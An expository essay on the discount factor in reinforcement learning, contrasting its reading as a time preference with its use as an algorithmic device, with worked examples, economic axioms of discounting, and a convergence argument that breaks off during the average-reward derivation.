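# The discount factor in reinforcement learning: time preference or algorithmic device

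## What the discount factor does and the two ways of reading it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

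Many of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms contain a discount factor, but researchers disagree about what it is, and the same code often fits both of the main readings. The first treats the factor as part of the goal, because the agent or the person who built it prefers to have reward sooner. The second treats it as a setting of the learning algorithm, which people put below 1 to keep sums finite or improve learning.

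### States, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, a complete description of the situation, and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a program that manages a warehouse, the state could be the stock on the shelves, the action an order to a supplier, and the reward the day's profit. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

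A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. It can be undiscounted, which means a plain sum, or discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The environment and the policy can both involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value function V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy.

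Everything after the first term of that sum contains a factor γ. Taking it out leaves r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is just the return from the next state. So the value of a state obeys an equation that looks only one step ahead, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to key concepts, explains that the value of a starting point is the reward you expect there plus the value of wherever you land next. The equation for the best possible policy has the same form, except that the agent takes whichever action makes the right-hand side largest. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates that right-hand side for each action from experience and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. A smaller γ gives the future part of the estimate less weight relative to the immediate reward.

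Some tasks end, as a game of chess does. Researchers call them episodic. Their rewards add up to a finite number, so γ can equal 1. Other tasks simply continue: Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, list routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data center. In a continuing task the plain sum can grow without limit, and then it cannot rank policies. A policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both total infinity. At γ = 0.9 their totals are 10 and 20, and the comparison works again. (Comparing the average reward per step would also work, with no discount factor at all.)

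Discounting also affects tasks that end. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Without discounting, the agent has no reason to hurry, since a late arrival earns the same 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward 10 steps away is worth about 0.35 and a reward 20 steps away about 0.12, so the agent does best by taking the shortest path. This preference for speed is helpful if the task's designer wanted the agent to arrive quickly, but otherwise it changes the task.

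### Effective horizon and half-life

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, the rough number of steps over which rewards still count. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning algorithms that search a tree of possible futures usually use this formula to turn γ into a search depth. The half-life is the number of steps after which the weight has fallen to one half. Solving γ^t = 0.5 for t gives ln(0.5)/ln(γ).

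| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. The weight at the horizon is about 0.35 for γ = 0.9 and 0.37 for γ = 0.99, and in both cases more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. A late reward can therefore determine which action is best if it is large enough. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count equally.

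The discount factor applies per step, so we also need to know how long a step lasts to judge how patient an agent is. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and more than three months for a program that places one order a day.

### A preference or a device

OpenAI illustrates the first reading with the everyday idea that cash now is better than cash later. Strictly, time preference means caring less about a reward only because it comes later, regardless of any risk of losing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the discount factor in economics this way, as a fact about a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption that economists can derive from axioms about choice. Rawat adds that people in reinforcement learning often treat the same factor as a tuning parameter.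 It keeps infinite sums of rewards finite and makes the repeated updates of a value function converge to a single answer.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) presents both readings within a few lines of its introduction. According to the paper, discounting establishes a time preference for earlier rewards, and the size of γ also helps stabilize learning, so researchers have come to treat γ as a hyperparameter, a setting they choose to make training work. Zhao would ideally take γ from the task itself, because its value reflects the task's objective, but observes that with neural networks a lower γ generally gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even if the objective has no discounting.

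Recent experiments mostly treat γ as something to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) compared several discount factors to see which worked best, not to express a time preference, for a network that learns to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm. Larger factors helped with planning over long runs but made learning less stable. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) likewise treats the discount factor as a design choice in setting up a problem, and its results suggest that a shorter horizon may help, especially when the agent sees only part of the state.

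Giving the two uses of the discount factor separate names clears up much of the confusion. The evaluation discount is the discount factor in the objective by which the designer judges the finished agent. It is 1 if the score is a plain sum of rewards. The training discount is the discount factor inside the learning algorithm. Jiang and colleagues treat the evaluation discount as a fixed part of the problem and the training discount as a parameter of the planning algorithm. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses one symbol for the γ that produced a policy and another for the γ used to score it. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses a separate symbol for the evaluation discount.

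The discount factor used in training often differs from the one in the objective. OpenAI remarks that practitioners frequently set up an algorithm to optimize the undiscounted return but still use a discount factor when they estimate values. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a policy that is optimal at a small discount factor can be very poor for an objective with a large one. The paper also says that most applications are concerned with the undiscounted sum of rewards up to the end of the run, so the discount factor used for evaluation is usually large.

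One way to tell whether a given γ is a time preference or an algorithmic device is to imagine that the designer could simply be given the exact best policy at the evaluation discount. If the designer would then no longer want the training discount, that discount is an algorithmic device.

This test draws on an argument by Jiang and colleagues. They argue that if the agent plans with an exact model of its environment, the only reason to use a γ below the evaluation discount is to save computation, and the resulting policy is worse. If the model comes from limited data, there is a second reason, because a shorter horizon can keep the agent from fitting noise in the data. Neither reason applies if the agent is simply given the exact optimum.

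If the designer would still want the lower number, the stated evaluation discount was probably wrong, because the official score left out the designer's preference for promptness. The test therefore depends on knowing the designer's real score. For a research group that trains at 0.99 and reports the plain sum of rewards, 0.99 is clearly a device. The case is harder when a designer trains at 0.99 and never wrote down any other objective. One would have to ask how that designer would react to a policy that does worse over the next hundred steps and better over the next ten thousand.

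### An example with two loops

Naik and colleagues give a small example that can be worked out by hand. It is a continuing task with nine states, numbered 0 to 8, in two loops that share state 0. Each loop has four other states, so one trip around takes five steps. The agent chooses left or right in state 0 and moves on to the next state everywhere else. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing on the other four. The right loop gives nothing for four steps and then a reward of 2 on the fifth.

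If every payment counts equally, right is twice as good. It earns 2 every five steps, or 0.4 per step, and left earns 0.2.

Now discount. An agent that always goes left gets 1 immediately, and five steps later it stands in state 0 again with exactly the same prospects, which now carry the weight γ⁵. Its value L therefore satisfies L = 1 + γ⁵L, which gives

L = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

On the right, the 2 comes on the fifth step, after four steps of delay, so its weight is γ⁴. The value R satisfies R = 2γ⁴ + γ⁵R, which gives

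R = 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

Naik (2019) writes out the same two formulas in the lecture slides *Discounting*. The denominators are equal, so only the numerators matter, and right beats left exactly when 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.841.

| γ | Value of always going left | Value of always going right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | left |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
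| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 | right |

The environment and the rewards are the same in every row. In a later lecture, *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) makes the general point that the best policy depends on the discount factor. Naik and colleagues conclude that for algorithms like Q-learning, which choose the action with the highest estimated value, γ is more than a hyperparameter because it "actually changes the problem being solved". They add that choosing actions by discounted value is a way of solving the problem and should not be treated as a definition of it. A designer can therefore intend γ as an algorithmic device and still change what the agent does by using it.

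Suppose a designer trains at 0.8 but judges the result at 0.9. The agent learns to go left and scores 2.44, when going right would have scored 3.20. Jiang and colleagues call this shortfall the planning loss and measure it at the state where it is largest, which here is state 0, with a loss of 0.76. This designer would drop the 0.8 if given the right-hand policy, so the 0.8 was only an algorithmic device, and it worked badly in this environment.

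A second designer also trains at 0.8, but this designer values a payment a fifth less for every step it is delayed. The evaluation discount is therefore also 0.8, left is the correct answer, and an offer of the exact optimum would not change the designer's choice. Both designers' agents circle the left loop forever, and an observer could not tell the two cases apart by watching the agents or reading the training code.

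This ambiguity matters to anyone trying to work out what an agent is for, because a discount factor of 0.8 doesn't by itself show whether the designer is impatient. The second designer is impatient, so 0.8 is part of the goal and 1.49 is what the agent's situation in state 0 is worth. The first designer is not impatient and uses 0.8 to limit an estimate. For that designer, 1.49 is a number the algorithm uses to pick actions, and it leaves out much of the later reward the designer cares about.

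## Discounting as a preference and the axioms behind it

The second designer in the two-loop example values a payment a fifth less for every step of delay. Economists have modelled preferences of this kind since 1937, when Paul Samuelson published a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility". In his discounted-utility model, a person ranks plans of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂, … by the sum

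U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

Here u(c) is the person's well-being in a period with consumption c, and ρ is the discount rate per period. If we write γ for 1/(1 + ρ), the sum becomes a discounted return with well-being in place of reward. The designer's factor of 0.8 corresponds to a discount rate of 25% per step.

According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), Samuelson wanted a formula that could handle more than two periods. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum, and he disavowed any connection between the model and welfare. Economists nevertheless soon used it both to describe how people choose and to advise them on how they should. The paper attributes this to the model's simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since nobody had evidence that it was right.

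Earlier economists had explained patience by several factors. In 1834, John Rae named the wish to leave an inheritance, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the attraction of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's formula represents all of them with a single number. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish time preference from time discounting, their broader term for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty.

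### From stationarity to a single factor

Samuelson assumed his formula. Tjalling Koopmans asked which conditions on a person's preferences would lead to it. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered consumption programs that go on forever. The conditions are easiest to follow in the version of Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, who repaired some of the mathematics. Two of them do most of the work:

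- Stationarity: if two programs start with the same consumption, you can delete that first period and move everything else up by one, and the preference between the programs stays the same.
- Independence: how you trade off today against tomorrow does not depend on what you will consume after that.

The other axioms are more technical. They require that preferences be complete and continuous, that the first period matter, and that the very remote future matter only a little.

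With these conditions, the value of a program x₁, x₂, x₃, … is a sum with one term per period:

V = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …

So far the functions u₁, u₂, u₃ could be quite different from each other. Now put the same consumption in front of every program, which delays everything else by one period. The ranking then depends on u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + …, and by stationarity it is the same ranking as before. Two sums of this kind that rank all programs alike can differ only in their unit and their zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So there is one positive number γ for which u₂ is γ times u₁, u₃ is γ times u₂, and so on, apart from constants that affect no comparison. That gives

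V = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

γ has to be below 1, because otherwise the remote future would count as much as the present or more. This implies impatience. If α is better than β, then having α first and β second beats the opposite order by (1 − γ)(u(α) − u(β)), which is positive. Koopmans derived impatience in his 1960 paper, although Rawat lists it next to stationarity as one of Koopmans's starting points.

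Independence is hard to defend as a description of people's preferences. Koopmans admitted it was not very realistic, and Samuelson remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday affects how he chooses between wine and milk today. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot represent a preference for variety in restaurants unless the state records where the agent ate last night.

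Koopmans's approach also had a technical flaw. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that he applied his conditions to every conceivable program, which forces utility to be bounded, and that he had not foreseen this. At γ = 0.9, for example, well-being that starts at 1 and grows by 20% per period contributes 1, then 1.08, then 1.17 after discounting, and the sum is infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues restrict the conditions to programs with a finite discounted sum, so their theorem also covers unbounded utility.

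None of this shows that anyone ought to be impatient. One argument for impatience is that if you earn interest forever and do not discount, you always do better by putting off consumption for another year, so you never consume anything. Frederick and colleagues object that this assumes an infinite life and well-being that rises almost in proportion to consumption. They find more compelling the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that our later selves share fewer of our present hopes and plans, so it can be reasonable to care about them less. But that argument depends on how people change, and it does not obviously apply to an agent whose reward function stays the same for the whole run.

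### Time consistency and preference reversals

There is a shorter route to the exponential form if we take for granted that a delay of t has some weight D(t). Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, a paper on training robots, start from the condition that an extra delay s reduces the weight by the same proportion however much time t has already passed. In symbols, D(t + s)/D(t) = D(s), or

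D(t + s) = D(t)D(s)

In whole steps, the condition D(t + s) = D(t)D(s) gives D(2) = D(1)D(1), D(3) = D(2)D(1) and so on, so D(t) = γ^t, where γ = D(1). In continuous time, taking logarithms gives ln D(t + s) = ln D(t) + ln D(s). The only continuous functions that satisfy this are straight lines through zero, so D(t) = e^(−λt) for some rate λ. A robot that acts every h seconds then needs γ = e^(−λh). If it uses γ = 0.99 at ten actions per second and its engineers increase that to twenty, they need γ = √0.99, or about 0.995, to keep the same preference over seconds.

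Hyperbolic discounting breaks the condition. Its weights are D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply they fall. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives an example with k = 1, where the first step of waiting cuts a reward's weight by 1/2 and the tenth cuts it by only 1/11. An agent with such weights can change its mind just because time passes. The table shows a choice between $100 on some day and $110 the day after, with k = 0.2 per day.

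| Days until the $100 | Present value of the $100 | Present value of the $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.33 | 34.38 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | tie |
| 1 | 83.33 | 78.57 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | $100 |

A month ahead, this person plans to wait for the $110, but when the day comes, they take the $100. An exponential discounter always compares 100 with 110γ, so anyone with a daily factor γ above about 0.909 waits, whether the payment is a day or a year away. Economists call such preferences time-consistent because they don't change as the payment gets closer.

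Exponential discounting guarantees consistency only if the discount factor stays the same. Someone who uses 0.95 per day today and 0.9 per day tomorrow discounts exponentially on both days, but may still change their mind about whether to take $100 tomorrow or $110 the day after. Today they plan to wait for the $110, since a one-day delay at 0.95 reduces its value to $104.50, which is still more than $100. Tomorrow they take the $100, since at 0.9 the $110 is worth only $99.

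The Bellman equation relies on time consistency because it values the next state with the same function the agent will use once it gets there. Under hyperbolic discounting, the plan that is best from today's point of view depends on how many steps have passed, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot carry it out. Moghimi and colleagues criticize the earlier *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* for overlooking this. They let the policy depend on time as well, and their agents did better on Atari games.

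### How well the model fits people

Frederick and colleagues reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that virtually every assumption of the discounted-utility model fails in at least some situations. In a study by the economist Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. The rate also depended on the amount. On average, $15 now was worth as much as $60 in a year, a rate of 139%, but $3,000 now was worth as much as $4,000 in a year, a rate of 29%.

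Discounting also depends on how people think of the delay. People who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to get it immediately, while people who expected it immediately asked for $126 to wait a year. People discount losses less than gains, and many would rather take a loss now than later. Most prefer a job with rising wages to an otherwise identical job with falling wages, although anyone with a positive discount rate should prefer the higher pay first.

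Many researchers have observed the reversal between $100 and $110, or a similar one, in people and pigeons. They usually ask people about both dates in one session, so the results do not quite show that the same person would switch when the day came.

The evidence for a hyperbolic curve is also weaker than it looks. Across studies, discount rates are lower for longer delays, but this pattern disappeared when Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. Daniel Read found roughly equal rates for three successive eight-month periods, but a lower rate when he asked about the whole 24 months at once. People may discount more when a delay is divided into shorter periods, which could explain much of the apparent decline in rates over longer delays.

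Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that these patterns don't count against discounting as a standard of rationality, since people regularly violate such standards. Frederick and colleagues had pointed out that people who make these choices don't regard them as mistakes, and that the choices need not violate any principle those people accept. This seems right at least for rising wages, which a person can want without being confused about anything. But a designer still has to decide which preferences to give a machine, and Pitis's axioms are about that decision.

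### Seven axioms for an agent

Pitis considers preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with a policy to follow from then on. He uses prospects rather than single recorded runs because a run that went well leaves out the risks the agent took along the way. He also assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier events. A designer can satisfy this assumption by including whatever matters about the past in the state.

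The agent may also face gambles between prospects, such as a coin toss that decides which one it gets. The seven axioms, in plain words, are:

1. Asymmetry: if the agent prefers p to q, it does not also prefer q to p.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is no better than q, and q is no better than r, then p is no better than r.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers p to q, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting r instead.
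4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, a gamble with a high enough chance of p and otherwise r is better than q, and q is better than a gamble with a high enough chance of r and otherwise p.
5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies are equally good if they differ only in situations that never come up.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for what to do after its next action in the same way before and after it takes that action.
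7. Horizon continuity: following policy A for n steps and then switching to B becomes about as good as following A forever, as n grows.

The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory, and the independence axiom among them is about gambles, not periods of time. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent that satisfies these four axioms has a utility function U and prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected U. U is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

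Now take one state s and one action a, and let only the later policy Π vary. Before acting, the agent ranks the possible policies by U(s, a then Π). After acting, but before it sees the next state s′, it ranks them by the expected value of U(s′, Π). By the sixth axiom the two rankings are the same. The two functions can therefore differ only by an added constant, which Pitis writes R(s,a), and a positive multiplier, Γ(s,a):

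U(s, a then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This is the Bellman equation with a discount Γ that can vary between states and actions, because the argument applies to each state and action separately. Such variation can be quite natural, since an action that takes a minute should discount the future more than one that takes a second.

Koopmans's independence condition doesn't allow today's consumption to change the weight on the whole future, because the best way to divide consumption between today and tomorrow would then depend on how good the rest of the future was. Pitis makes no such assumption about separate periods. An ordinary Markov decision process with a constant γ below 1 also satisfies all seven axioms, so a constant factor is rational by this standard but not required.

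The multiplier Γ can even exceed 1. Earlier work by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein arrived at the same recursion but excluded this case, because they assumed that every run has bounded utility. If an agent repeats one action in one state forever and Γ is above 1 there, the utility of the run can grow without limit. Pitis answers that such a run may be impossible, and that there is no need to define a chess program's preferences about playing the same pawn move forever.

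He gives an example in which an agent tries to stay on a high path and trips half of the time. Each attempt earns 25 and has Γ = 1.2, and an agent that trips continues with a prospect worth 80. The utility X of trying to stay satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

which gives X = 182.5. An agent that never tripped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of that is zero. Only the seventh axiom limits Γ, because it requires the weight on the far future to shrink towards zero in the long run.

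### The Cliff Example

Pitis also gives a set of preferences that no constant factor fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Its designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down immediately | 80 |
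| Take one step on the middle path, then jump down | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice, immediately | 70 |
| Take one step on the high path, then jump down twice | 60 |

The preferences behind these numbers don't look irrational. The low path is the best place to be, getting there sooner is better, and the middle path is a bad place to stay.

Suppose that γ is constant and that each step has a reward that depends only on the path and the action. One step on the middle path followed by a jump is worth 70, and the jump alone is worth 80, so the reward for the step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, a step on the high path has the reward 60 − 70γ. An agent that stays on a path forever gets that reward at every step, so the value of staying is the reward divided by 1 − γ. The difference between the middle and the high path is

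[(70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ)]/(1 − γ) = 10

So the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than the high path at every γ, although the designer valued it at 50 less. At γ = 0.9, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path is worth −30.

A variable discount factor fits all seven numbers. In Pitis's solution, a step on the high path has reward 25 and Γ = 0.5, so staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step on the middle path has reward 0 and Γ = 0.875, so staying there forever is worth 0.

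The result depends on having only three states. A designer who wants a constant γ can add the time t and the product of all the Γs so far to the state. Multiplying each reward by that product and dividing by γ^t then gives the same totals as before. But the reward for a step now depends on what the agent did earlier, which makes it harder to write down and to learn.

### One optimum, many discount factors

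A constant factor can always describe the best policy, however. Write U\*(s,a) for the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U\*(s′) for the utility of acting optimally from the next state. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function reproduces all of these utilities:

R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

He calls the result the optimizing Markov decision process (MDP). The proof takes one line. Adding γE[U\*(s′)] to both sides of the equation gives the Bellman equation for a problem with reward R and discount factor γ, whose solution is U\*. The best action in each state is therefore unchanged.

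On the cliff, the best policy is to jump down as soon as possible. These are the rewards that make it optimal at three different discount factors:

| Action | U\* | Reward at γ = 0 | Reward at γ = 0.5 | Reward at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low path: continue | 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Middle path: jump | 80 | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| Middle path: stay one step | 70 | 70 | 30 | −2 |
| High path: jump | 70 | 70 | 30 | −2 |
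| High path: stay one step | 60 | 60 | 25 | −3 |

At γ = 0 the agent maximizes only its next reward and still acts optimally, because each reward includes the value of the whole future. A perfect agent behaves the same way in all three columns. In the two-loop example, by contrast, the first designer lowered γ without changing the rewards, and this changed the best policy.

The formula means that we can choose γ freely when we only want to describe the best behaviour. It is not a practical shortcut, because you need to know the optimal utilities before you can calculate the rewards.

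The choice of γ matters for worse policies. Staying on the middle path forever is worth 70 in the γ = 0 column, 60 in the γ = 0.5 column and −20 in the γ = 0.9 column. Staying on the high path is worth 60, 50 and −30. The middle path is worth more than the high path in all three columns, but the designer prefers the high path.

Pitis derives a formula for the size of the error. For a policy that stays in one state forever, it reduces to

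u = v − [(Γ − γ)/(1 − Γ)] × (v\* − v)

where u is the true utility of the policy, v is its value in the optimizing MDP and v\* is the optimal value. At γ = 0.9, both ways of staying put fall short of the optimum by 100 in the optimizing MDP. For the high path the formula gives −30 + 0.8 × 100 = 50, which is 20 below the true optimum of 70. For the middle path it gives −20 + 0.2 × 100 = 0, which is 80 below the true optimum of 80. So two agents can look equally far from optimal when one is doing four times as badly.

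If v equals v\*, the error disappears. But Pitis suggests that the preferences we want a general-purpose agent to serve may be so complex that no agent acts on them perfectly. A designer who compares two imperfect agents by their discounted scores can then pick the wrong one, even if the rewards and the discount factor describe the best policy exactly.

### What a constant factor requires

In a 2017 paper on unifying task specification in reinforcement learning, Martha White proposed a variable discount for practical reasons. The discount depends on the transition (the state, the action and the next state) and lies between 0 and 1. A discount of 0 removes all later rewards, so the end of an episode can be written as a transition with a discount of 0. The same equations can therefore cover both tasks that end and tasks that continue.

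Pitis presents the seven axioms as a justification for a slightly more general version of White's approach. Pitis's Γ can exceed 1, though it depends only on the state and action, not on the next state. White proved that standard algorithms converge when the factor is at most 1. Pitis left a full convergence proof for the more general case to later work.

Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney take up a related question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). The reward hypothesis is the idea that we can express any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. To find out what it assumes, they combine the expected utility axioms with one condition about time. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same transition t in front of both. The condition, which they state in terms of gambles, amounts to

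U(t then A) − U(t then B) = γ(t)[U(A) − U(B)]

If this holds for all A and B, then U(t then A) − γ(t)U(A) is the same number for every future A. Calling that number the reward r(t) gives U(t then A) = r(t) + γ(t)U(A). The discount is constant only if we also assume that γ(t) is the same for every transition. Koopmans's conditions lead to a constant factor without assuming it directly, because they treat every period alike and keep the periods separate.

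### Separating time preference from risk attitude

All of these recursions take an expected value over what happens next, so an agent that maximizes them is indifferent between a certain reward of 35 and an even chance of a reward of 70 or nothing. Many people would take the certain 35. Moghimi and colleagues let the designer choose the agent's attitude to risk and the discount function separately.

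They illustrate this with an 8-by-8 grid where the agent can only move up or right. Six targets lie along the diagonal, and the run ends when the agent enters one. The first five targets pay 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, and 70 or 20. The sixth and farthest pays 40 or 30. Where a target has two possible rewards, they are equally likely. The agent cannot wait, so its only real decision is which target to head for.

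To express caution, Moghimi and colleagues replace the expected return with the entropic risk measure, −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)], where G is the return. A larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. At γ = 0.8, the second target has an expected discounted value of 17.92, but at β = 0.5 it is worth only 1.39, because half of the time it pays nothing. The best target turns out to be different for each of the six combinations they tried:

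| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2nd target | 1st target |
| Averse, β = 0.5 | 3rd target | 5th target |
| More averse, β = 1.5 | 4th target | 6th target |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both cautious agents choose a farther one. The hyperbolic curve falls faster at first and more slowly later. The risk-neutral agent chooses between the first two targets, where the steeper curve favours the nearer one. The cautious agents avoid those two because they might give no reward. Among the remaining targets, the curve is flatter, so waiting for a better reward reduces its value less. Changing the discount function can therefore make an agent look more or less patient, depending on its attitude to risk.

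To plan with such preferences, the agent must track the time and the rewards it has collected. Moghimi and colleagues show that in tasks that never end, it can eventually stop. With a smooth utility function, discounting makes distant rewards so small that the agent becomes almost risk-neutral about them. It can therefore follow its attitudes to time and risk up to some planning horizon, then switch to an ordinary policy with a constant γ. They also prove a bound on how much the agent loses by switching.

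## Discounting as a convergence device and the case for average reward

A designer with no preference for early rewards may still use a γ below 1 to keep endless sums finite. If no reward is larger than Rmax, the discounted return can never exceed

Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + … = Rmax/(1 − γ)

This is Rmax times the effective horizon. A factor below 1 also guarantees that the usual way of computing values arrives at an answer.

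### Why the calculation converges

Value iteration is a standard method for a program that knows the rules of its environment. It starts with a guess for the value of every state and then replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

new V(s) = the highest, over all actions, of [ r + γ × expected V(s′) ]

A sweep is one pass through all the states. To see why the guesses settle down, suppose we run one sweep on each of two different sets of guesses, V and W, whose largest difference in any state is D. For a given state and action, the reward r is the same in both calculations and cancels when we subtract. This leaves γ times an average of differences that are all at most D, so the two scores differ by at most γD. Since this holds for every action, the highest scores also differ by at most γD, and so V and W are at most γD apart after the sweep. Mathematicians call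 an update with this property a contraction.

Now let W be the correct optimal values. A sweep leaves them unchanged, since they solve the Bellman equation. Each sweep therefore cuts the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size, and after k sweeps at most γ^k of the original error remains. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction, we need γ^k ≤ 0.01, which takes k = ln(0.01)/ln(γ) sweeps, rounded up.

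| γ | Sweeps that guarantee a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |

The same numbers determine how far ahead a planner needs to look. At γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first 459 steps can add up to at most 1% of the limit Rmax/(1 − γ).

Convergence is no longer guaranteed at γ = 1. Suppose an environment alternates between states A and B and never gives a reward, and we start by guessing a value of 1 for A and 0 for B. Every sweep gives each state the other's old value, so the guesses swap forever. At γ = 0.9 they become 0 and 0.9, then 0.81 and 0, and shrink towards the correct value, 0. Without discounting, the Bellman equation also has more than one solution, since 5 and 5 satisfy it as well as 0 and 0.

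However, convergence can be slow when γ is high. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) ran Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to reach a goal. The agent learned more slowly with higher discount factors and settled on a worse policy with low ones.

### "Better in every state" does not rank all policies

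Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that the usual goal of discounted reinforcement learning is not well defined for continuing tasks once the agent uses function approximation. Researchers normally call a policy optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. This definition gives only a partial order, because if one policy is better in some states and worse in others, neither policy ranks above the other.

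Discounting does no harm when the agent uses a table with one entry per state, because some policy is then best in every state at once, as the mathematicians Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959. But large problems need a more compact model, such as a neural network, which often can't represent that policy. The agent then has to choose among the policies it can represent, and none of those may be best in every state.

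A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a machine is in state A or state B with equal probability at every step, whatever it does. Action x earns 1 in A and nothing in B. Action y earns nothing in A and 1.2 in B. The machine should obviously do x in A and y in B, but its controller cannot tell the states apart and must follow the same rule in both. These are the values at γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Average reward per step |
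|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Always y | 5.4 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

Always choosing x gives a higher value in A, while always choosing y gives a higher value in B. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, because choosing x more often raises the value in A but lowers it in B. So no policy that this controller can carry out is best in both states.

### Why averaging removes the discount factor

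To compare any two policies, we need one score for each. A natural candidate is a weighted average of the values of all states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by the long-run share of time the policy spends there. We call the resulting score J.

Suppose we pick a state at random according to the long-run shares and let the policy take one step. The next state then follows the same shares, because they no longer change in the long run, so its expected value is J again. The Bellman equation then gives

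J = average reward + γJ

and so

J = average reward/(1 − γ)

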